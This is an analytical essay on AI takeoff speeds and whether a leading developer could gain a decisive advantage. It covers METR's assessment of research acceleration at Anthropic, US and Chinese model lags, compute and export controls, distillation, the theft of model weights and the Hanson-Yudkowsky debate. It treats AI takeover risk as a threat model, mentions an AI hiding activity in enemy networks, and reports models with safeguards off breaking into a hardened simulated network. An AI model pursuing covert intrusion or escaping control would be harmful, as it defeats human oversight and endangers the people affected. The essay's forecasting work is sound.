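Paul Christiano made the best-known case against an abrupt takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already speed up research and economic growth by almost as much. The world would therefore change rapidly for a period before superintelligence. As a test, he predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even his "slow" takeoff was very fast by historical standards.

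If he is right, small leads matter less. When the leader reaches a dangerous level of AI, its rivals have a slightly worse version and have already used it in their own research, factories and armies. The leader's advantage is the difference between the two versions, which is much smaller than the difference between superintelligence and today's world.

People who expect an abrupt takeoff often argue that small differences in design can have enormous effects. For example, chimpanzees have brains much like ours but less than a tenth of our technology. Christiano replied that evolution was not trying to produce useful animals, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful, so they will notice and exploit each intermediate step. This is a fair answer about chimpanzees, but it is less convincing for tasks that have a threshold. An AI that can hide 95% of its activity in an enemy's network still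 gets caught, so it is no use for a surprise attack until it can hide all of it, even if its ability to hide improved smoothly.

AI Impacts, Grace's research group, searched several dozen technological trends for sudden jumps, meaning advances that would have taken a century or more at the earlier pace. It found them in a minority of the trends. At least one was of great military importance, because nuclear weapons abruptly increased the explosive power of a given weight of bomb. The survey is less informative about self-improvement, since a more powerful bomb doesn't help researchers design the next one.

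By November 2026 Christiano's timelines had become much shorter. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said there was "maybe a 1/3 chance that we have superintelligence within one year" if development did not slow, and he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. His main short-term worry was a feedback loop. He said AI development is increasingly automated, which rapidly increases the quality and quantity of the labour that goes into it.

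Christiano may have changed his timing more than his theory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thought that the world Christiano now describes is, apart from the dates, remarkably close to what he might have described ten years earlier. Christiano could still pass his own test, which concerns world output, because economies might take years to make use of a superintelligence that arrived in 2027. But he argued that slightly worse AI would transform the economy first. World output is growing far more slowly than 19% a year, so superintelligence by late 2027 would come before most of the intermediate stage he expected.

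### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Much of this shift in opinion came from one investigation. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models.

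The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

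METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, so people were still involved. METR was therefore measuring a stage before the full automation where Forethought's model starts.

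Cotra's formula suggests that doubling the pace of AI progress takes about ten times as much research labour. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute has not sped up, algorithms must advance three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allowed a range of two to three times. Since research output grows with the square root of labour, this takes four to nine times as much labour. She raised the estimate to about ten to account for the easy ideas that faster research has already used up. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times.

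Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted evidence, pointed out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If a tenfold gain in labour has doubled the speed of progress, as in her figures, the next doubling will need several times as much labour again. That could happen, because AI labour can grow in ways a human workforce can't. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR had found no obvious bottleneck to prevent further acceleration over the next year.

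Outsiders cannot properly check the twofold figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions weaken the public case for the figure. They are also slight evidence about rivals, because Anthropic evidently believes it knows things that would help them catch up.

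### One company or the whole field

Faster research at Anthropic does not necessarily lengthen anyone's lead. If only the leader doubles its speed, a six-month lead grows within a year to 18 months at the follower's pace, and the argument for decisive advantage depends on this kind of growth. The time lead halves if both double their speed on the same day, for the reason Kokotajlo gave in his retraction.

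METR's assessment covered one company, so it isn't enough to tell these cases apart. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. It did not interpret 1.4 as the speed-up of the field as a whole.

Public scores for each company's models suggest something closer to one company catching up with the other. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts still running in November 2026, looked at the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic separately. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in the second half of 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so neither is moving at four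 times its original pace. OpenAI led for a while after its speed-up, but then Anthropic caught up.

The second speed-up may have little to do with AI doing research. OpenAI and Anthropic may have adopted the same technique, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning (training by trial and error on problems that a computer can mark), with Anthropic doing so about a year later. nostalgebraist asked why that shouldn't be the default explanation. If that is right, OpenAI's head start lasted about a year before the technique spread to a rival. METR saw internal evidence that pointed to AI as the main cause, but redactions have kept the public from comparing the two explanations.

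Another possibility is a single jump in capability. Anthropic's Mythos models, a larger class introduced in 2026, scored well above their predecessors. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, fit the data well. A jump widens the capability gap only until rivals build a model of the same class, while a lasting increase in pace keeps widening it.

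In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) granted that the public models' scores can be read as a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but he thought this reading fails once unreleased models are included. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is pulling away. A leader that keeps its best models private looks slower than it is, and its rivals may also be holding models back.

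Anthropic and OpenAI are both automating their AI research. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. These figures measure how much AI the companies use, not how much faster they progress, but they make it unlikely that only one company has a feedback loop.

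METR's longest-running measure of progress across the field is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The time horizon of the best public models had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

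This progress is very fast, but it may not still be speeding up. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* already described the growth as tenfold a year, which is also a doubling every 3.6 months. METR has changed its tasks since, so the comparison is approximate. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, a leader three months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its follower can. The trend also tracks the best public models regardless of who made them, so it would look the same whether one company made all the progress or several took turns leading.

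### OpenAI's pretraining record

Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called *pretraining*, and their *loss* measures how badly they predict text they have not seen. In 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing these results gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

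Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, the decline should have slowed.

This does not mean that OpenAI's models are getting better seven times as fast. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, mostly because o3 had more reinforcement learning. The recent data show the opposite mismatch, with a sharp break in loss but none in the capability indices. According to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet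 och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR hypothesized in December that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing a long answer, which a test of predicting the next word can't detect.

It is also unclear whether automated research caused the break. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that METR should have considered a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Around March 2026 it released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company had fixed its problems, it could apply its backlog of ideas and put previously unusable computing power into pretraining. gw did not claim that this was definitely right, but thought it should be the default explanation.

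Which explanation is right matters for OpenAI's lead. If the break came from a backlog, the faster progress would end when the backlog ran out, and some of it would only have recovered ground OpenAI had lost. If AI-driven research caused the break, loss could keep falling at the new rate or faster, and OpenAI would have an advantage in research speed until other companies had an equivalent. Ten months of data can't distinguish the two explanations.

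Comparison with other companies would help. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time. But OpenAI tested its models on private code that Anthropic presumably doesn't have, so the two curves can't be used to measure the distance between the companies. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wanted shared measures so that companies could agree when to slow down. These measures would also show for the first time how far apart the companies are.

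### How likely is an explosion soon?

Forecasters who accept most of this evidence still disagree about how soon AI will surpass human experts. In a November 2026 debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

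Part of the disagreement arises because small changes in the loop's rate of acceleration can dramatically change when things happen, as Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *Quickly, There's No Time*. In Forethought's model, for instance, a thousandfold improvement takes three years if r is 1.2 and twelve if r is 0.8, and the evidence on r is too rough to rule out either. Even if an explosion is likely, it may not be likely that one company will have it alone. If Kokotajlo is right about the date and several companies automate their research within a few months of one another, the gap between them will depend on how far apart they were at the start and how quickly each can use what the others discover.

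## How large current leads are and how rivals close them

The third premise is that rivals cannot close the gap in time. So far, rivals have stayed close. At the end of 2026 the leading American companies are weeks or a few months apart, and the best Chinese models are some months behind them, although Chinese companies have far fewer chips.

### Leads at the end of 2026

The lead of closed models over open-weight models is the easiest to measure. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access over the internet. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download.

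*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date a public closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day each day until somebody releases a new model, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

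The research organisation Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. In its data, which run to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, ranging from four to 14. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so China may have caught up somewhat, but the two averages don't cover the same models. In July 2026 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

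Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Moonshot announced an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found it less than two months behind on the popular Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to agents and short coding problems, but four to five months behind on Epoch's index. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot listed, but none of the 35 tested hacking, and few tested mathematics. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

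Percentages are even harder to interpret. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 8% below the best closed model, which corresponds to a lag of three months. A 3% gap could mean a lag of a week or half a year, depending on how fast scores are rising.

Scores are also a poor guide to whether anyone can use a model for real work. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, a shorter lag than Ergo's. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

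All of these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, but a time lead depends on how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. By extending trend lines, scaling01 estimated that the two fastest Chinese companies would need almost nine months from April 2026 to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to selected partners that month. Measured the first way, the lag at the time was about five months.

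In hacking, at least, the follower caught up faster than that. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's October model matched one that Anthropic had released in June. AISI's earlier *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag of six to seven months for the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking skill.

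A short lag can mean complete failure on a particular task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, the two Astra models broke into it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never did. A rival a few months behind would have had no success on this task.

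The leading American companies are closer to one another than to Chinese companies, although their order changes. In July, scaling01 found OpenAI and Anthropic on nearly the same path on the Artificial Analysis index, with Google behind the best Chinese companies. OpenAI's best model has at times been 1.6 months ahead of the long-run trend on Epoch's index and at other times 5.7 months behind it.

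The largest weakness of comparing public models is that it leaves out unreleased ones. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected partners did. A related model, Claude Fable 5, was released to the public in June, 15 weeks after staff first had access to Mythos Preview. Anyone comparing public models that spring could have underestimated Anthropic's lead by more than three months. The error might partly cancel out if Chinese companies also hold models back, but scaling01 thought they do less safety testing, so they probably release sooner.

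### From months to ratios

METR's latest doubling time for the length of task that AI can complete, 3.6 months, turns these leads into ratios:

| Lead | Length | Leader's task length as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed over best open-weight model (Raschka) | 93 days | 1.8 |
| Closed over open-weight, average for 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 2.2 |
| Best closed over best American open-weight model (Raschka) | 177 days | 3.1 |
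| United States over China (Chhabra) | 6 to 9 months | 3.2 to 5.7 |
| United States over China, Anthropic's goal for 2028 | 12 to 24 months | 10 to 100 |

The ratio depends heavily on the doubling time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated a ratio of 1.74 from a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag gives a ratio of 2.3. The report also estimated that open models were doubling every 3.9 months, which would have closed the gap in about eleven months. If closed models now double every 3.6 months and open models still take 3.9, the gap will grow instead.

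Today's leads therefore amount to a factor of about two to six in task length. That is enough to win customers but far short of the thousandfold gaps that an abrupt takeoff would produce. At the present rate of progress, a two-year lead would amount to a factor of about 100.

### Nine times the compute

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argued that the main American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. The ratio seems to have grown, since RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of total capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of about six.

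Export controls keep the United States' lead over China in computing power large. The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machines used to make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the best chips require, and China can't buy them. Anthropic's paper *2028* cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In another study it cites, the United States has about 11 times as much computing power as China if controls are tightened.

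Chinese companies also get access to restricted chips despite the controls. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cited trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips through Malaysia. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which is legal because the controls cover chip sales but not remote use. In December 2025 the White House also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. At that time, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point, 18 of the world's 20 largest clusters mainly used chips of the H200's generation. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecast that China would still rely partly on smuggling in 2027 and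 2028, and that its own chips would still be expensive and behind the frontier.

Parrack's ratio of nine compares the compute of whole countries, which is divided among several companies. Parrack put the ratio between one leading American company and a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5. The American company can run 3.5 times as many AI researchers and experiments, but it won't progress 3.5 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate one another's work and some experiments can't start until others finish. Parrack estimated that its research would be roughly 1.9 times as fast if both companies had equally capable AI.

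This is about the square root of 3.5, which is 1.87. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, a company needs four times the compute to double its speed. Cotra's formula would give the leader a larger advantage, since a company with 3.5 times as much of both labour and experimental compute would do 3.5 times as much research. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two, and no one has measured it at this scale.

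Compute not used for research can run AI workers in the economy or the army. If American and Chinese AI were equally good, the United States could still deploy about nine times as much of it. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If China put half its compute into research and one American project matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If three American projects each matched China's research compute, the ratio would be 15 to 1.

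The American lead would be weaker if China combined its chips in one project while American companies competed with one another. If the largest American company had a fifth of all American compute, it would have only 1.8 times as much as a united Chinese project, and by the square-root rule its research would be just a third faster. American companies would have to cooperate to use the country's full ninefold advantage for research.

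### Published methods and departing staff

Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with a fraction of the compute, so they must be drawing on work done elsewhere. Published research is the most obvious source. The Modern War Institute article lists three of the most important ideas in modern AI that their inventors published openly: the transformer architecture behind language models, step-by-step reasoning, and training on human feedback. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside developers produced improved versions within weeks.

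Newcomers have also caught up quickly. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that many Chinese companies needed only six months to get close to the best open models. Some had started work on large models only after DeepSeek's success.

The leading American companies have become more secretive, so the Modern War Institute article goes too far when it suggests that a brilliant insight will be public within months wherever it originates. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of its models from users, and Anthropic had METR redact evidence that might help competitors. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish a great deal, but Anthropic reports that Chinese companies seem to be moving away from open releases of their best models.

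Staff can take unpublished methods with them when they leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and by December 2026 Anthropic had the best public model. This is probably the clearest case of a leader losing its position to its former staff, although Anthropic also had five years and a lot of money to catch up.

The evidence that recruiting closes leads is weaker between countries. The share of top AI researchers working at American institutions fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while China's rose from 11% to 28%. But researchers moved between countries less over the same period, so the change mostly reflects people who stayed at home. DeepSeek's R1 paper has roughly 200 authors. Nearly all went to Chinese universities and almost half had never studied anywhere else, so DeepSeek evidently didn't need many recruits from American companies.

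### Distillation

In *distillation*, a developer sends a better model a very large number of questions and tasks, then trains its own weaker model to produce similar answers. It can also have the better model grade the weaker one's work. Neither method requires the better model's weights, and a paying customer can use either one from an ordinary account unless the seller notices.

According to Anthropic, Chinese companies open thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models. Chhabra told an audience in July that virtually all of China's leading labs were doing this, and that Anthropic was shutting down on the order of millions of accounts involved in it each week. In his view, distillation has halved the American lead, from the 12 to 18 months it would otherwise have been to six to nine.

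Outsiders can't check that estimate, and Chhabra's employer has a commercial interest in stopping the practice. According to the newsletter Interconnects, distillation contributed at most a relatively small amount to Kimi K3, and Moonshot succeeded mainly by scaling up known methods in data, algorithms and training environments.

A government test offers weak evidence in the other direction. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used a benchmark in which models must develop a working attack from a known software flaw. Kimi K3 beat other open-weight models but trailed the leading American ones by a wide margin. The Decoder suggested distillation, or training on another model's answers, as a possible reason. A distilled model would be weakest where the other model refuses to answer, and American companies try to block requests for cyberattacks.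 But the result would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into the model's hacking ability.

Distillation also takes compute, both to train the new model and to generate more data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Companies with so much less to spend have a strong reason to copy advances they can't afford to make themselves. But a leader can prevent rivals from distilling its best model by no longer selling access to it.

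### Stolen weights and stolen methods

A rival could close the gap by stealing the leader's model, even if the leader sells nothing. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in a little over six hours. The thief doesn't have to understand how the model works or repeat any of the training.

RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues) identified 38 distinct ways to steal a company's model weights, including bribing staff and exploiting unknown software flaws. It defined five levels of security, ranging from one that is enough against amateurs to one that would withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged that companies could not yet reach the fifth level and would probably need government help to do so. Parrack, who cites the study,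 wrote in October 2026 that the leading labs were still not on track to secure themselves against a state, and he therefore called the American lead "functionally illusory". In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner likewise saw a clear path for China to become competitive unless American labs drastically improved their security.

A rival that steals only the weights gets one finished model, which it can run in as many copies as its chips allow but must improve without the leader's methods. If American companies have nine times the compute, they can still run several times as many copies of the same model. Stolen methods can be worth more in the long run because they help with every later model, but they take longer to use and may require equipment the rival doesn't have.

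AI is also changing how model weights are stolen and protected. The Astra models can break into a hardened network that no model could enter in the summer, though nobody was actively defending it. A follower with AI that capable could use it to attack the leader's data centres, but by then the leader would have a newer model to find and repair the weaknesses first. Kokotajlo expects the leader to win this contest once it is well into an intelligence explosion. He may be right about hacking, but a follower could steal the weights before then, while the two sides are still nearly equal and people still guard the servers.

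### Independent discovery and the cryptography findings

A leader can't prevent a follower from making the same discovery independently. The leader's product often helps the follower by showing that something is possible, even when the developer hides how it works. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and concealed most of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Interconnects points out that DeepSeek did so faster than many American companies, which had also seen o1 and usually had more chips.

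In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

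Restricting access to the findings doesn't stop other people from looking for the same weaknesses. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argued that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. She favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, since defenders need it too.

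Two competitors reported findings in the same week, which supports this view. If a discovery depends mainly on having a good enough model, other companies should be able to make it once their models are that good. Raschka's figures, from a comparison prompted by the cryptography announcements, suggest that anyone could download a model as good as the best public one of early December within a few months. Reproducing the discoveries would take longer if they required unreleased models or an enormous amount of compute, and neither company has published enough to tell whether they did.

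A lead of a few months might be enough for decisive advantage. A government that could secretly read its rivals' communications for three months would have an enormous opportunity, even if everyone found the same weakness in the fourth month. But the rivals now know that weaknesses exist, and they can start to replace vulnerable systems before they know exactly what is wrong.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

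The economist Robin Hanson thought that exchange between projects would keep any of them from pulling ahead of the rest, however fast AI advanced. He debated the question with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008, and the debate later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They used "foom" to mean a sudden explosion of intelligence inside one project.

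Hanson thought that machine intelligence could lead to a world economy that doubles in weeks or months. But he expected the growth to involve a large part of the economy, as industrial growth had, because progress usually comes from many small innovations and very little of it from a few large ones. Each firm makes only a small share of the innovations it uses. It buys or copies the rest, and sells or leaks its own. A firm that cut itself off from this exchange would lose access to far more innovations than it kept from its competitors.

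Suppose a project makes 2% of the innovations it depends on and gets the rest from others. To progress as fast on its own, it would have to become 50 times as productive. If the others keep trading innovations with each other, they lose only the 2% that came from the isolated project.

Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is not like other products. Chimpanzees are similar to us but don't trade with people as near-equals, so he expected a few deep insights to matter more than thousands of minor ones. He also didn't expect AI projects to exchange improvements easily, because a skill or piece of knowledge from one system may be useless in another that works differently. Most important, an AI that improves itself can supply the innovations that a human project has to get from outside.

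In 2017 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself and surpassed earlier versions within days. Yudkowsky took its simplicity and speed as evidence for his side. Hanson answered that Go is a single narrow task, while an economy consists of a vast number of tasks with no such general solution.

Language models have since given some support to both views. Hanson thought highly of Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand, and expected AI to depend on large stores of such content. Modern models learn most of what they know through one general method, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. But they require thousands of staff and billions of dollars, and nearly all use the same basic architecture. An idea that works at one company therefore usually works at another, contrary to what Yudkowsky expected.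 The longest lag that Epoch found between American and Chinese models was 14 months.

This record supports Hanson's view of how advances have spread until now. It doesn't settle the argument, because Yudkowsky's claim was about an AI that no longer needs outside help. A project that finds 98% of its innovations itself loses little from isolation.

### Keeping the best model for internal use

The leader could use its best AI for research and sell only an inferior one, as in Kokotajlo's model of hoarding. It would keep most of the benefits of exchange while giving little back.

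The main cost of keeping the best model private is lost revenue. A company that sells a model three months behind its best is now selling something about as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download. Open-weight models also tend to be cheaper. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for the comparable open-weight GLM-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues attribute more than $65 billion in annualised revenue to Anthropic's coding and agent products, and much of that would be at risk if customers could get equal quality for less than half the price. Hoarding is therefore expensive for a leader with a close follower, but a leader two years ahead could keep its best model private and still sell the best product on the market.

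Companies have held models back for shorter periods. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and OpenAI cancelled the release of a model in September 2026 over safety concerns. Neither did so to gain an advantage over rivals, but both could use a model that the public could not. A company might also earn more in the long run by using its chips for research than by serving customers. If AI labour becomes the main input to research, serving customers will take chips away from work on the next model.

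The economist Parker Whitfill doubted that self-improvement would secure a lead. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which develops GPT-7, which develops GPT-8. If OpenAI sells GPT-8, a competitor can use it to develop GPT-9 without paying for the two earlier steps, and so take the lead while spending far less. Whitfill asked how OpenAI could prevent this, legally or technically.

One reply was that OpenAI could keep GPT-8 to itself and release weaker or more specialised models. Another was that it could sell GPT-8 but limit how much each customer uses, since a few thousand questions won't develop a new model if the research takes millions of hours of AI labour. Usage limits work only if the company can tell when many accounts belong to the same customer, and Chhabra's figures on distillation suggest that this is hard. Even a follower with unlimited access would have to pay for the compute, so Whitfill's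 case is more threatening when the follower is rich. Another commenter thought the lead might be lost anyway because someone would steal the weights.

Kokotajlo responds to all this by arguing that copying and spying happen at human speed. In his debate with Davidson he added, much as Bostrom had, that a project staffed by AI has no employees for a spy to recruit. Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but thought it had only accounted for a small part of the spread of technology and that published and commercially available products mattered more.

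Stolen weights are an exception, because the thief can run them within hours and then has AI as good as the leader's was on the day of the theft. Followers today are also not limited to human speed, because the best open-weight model can handle tasks more than half as long as the best closed model can. Kokotajlo's argument is stronger if the gap has already grown very large and the leader's security is good. But it then gives more reason to think a leader would keep a large lead than to think anyone will get one.

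### Can a lead be locked in?

Anthropic thinks the United States may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stops both evasion of export controls and distillation of American models. Like Anthropic, the think tank CNAS (2025) expected a compute advantage to reinforce itself and the gap with China to widen as export controls took effect.

Parrack's figures make such a lead look attainable if no advances spread between the two countries. If American research runs 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, a six-month lead grows in a year to nearly 17 months, measured at the Chinese pace. But if half of the leader's progress came from published work and other sources open to both, its overall speed would be only 1.3 times the follower's, and the lead would grow by less than four months in a year.

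A leader with more compute could stay ahead even after a rival stole everything else. Suppose the follower steals everything, including the methods, on the first day of a software explosion, but has only enough chips to do research at 1/1.9 of the leader's speed. If Forethought's returns-to-research parameter is set to 2 and the leader's first doubling takes six months, the leader improves a thousandfold in 20 months. The follower needs 38 months for the same progress. When the leader finishes, the follower has improved only about fourfold, so the leader is roughly 240 times as capable despite starting level. To stay close, the follower would have to keep stealing from an increasingly capable opponent.

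The public record doesn't yet show a lead of this kind developing. Since CNAS made its forecast in July 2025, AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking has fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7, even though the United States has had several times China's compute throughout. The best open-weight model is three months behind in general ability. Either compute gives a smaller advantage in research than Parrack's figures suggest, or the flow of ideas, model outputs and smuggled chips has been large enough to cancel that advantage.

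Anthropic would say that this is why the government has to close the loopholes. Its two measures would not address publication, departing staff, theft of weights, independent discovery or competition within the United States. Even if the measures succeeded completely, Anthropic and OpenAI might both be two years ahead of China but only weeks apart.

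## How long it takes to turn intelligence into physical power

A leader whose AI is far more capable than anyone else's does not yet have a bigger army or a richer economy. Under the fourth premise, it must turn its capability into power before the window closes, and leads like today's would give it between a few weeks and nine months. In that time it would have to test its inventions, build factories to make them and get soldiers or companies to use them, and each of these steps normally takes longer than nine months.

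### The slow pace of uptake

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known case for long delays. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and uptake, in which people and organisations change how they work. A sudden advance in methods speeds up only the first stage. They expect uptake to take decades, as it did for electricity, computers and the internet.

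For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Electrification alone didn't make factories much more efficient. The large gains came after owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers. They could only find out what worked by trying it, industry by industry.

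AI developers have met similar obstacles. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by practice, but that took more than two decades because developers had to keep each round of driving on real roads safe. A tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection.

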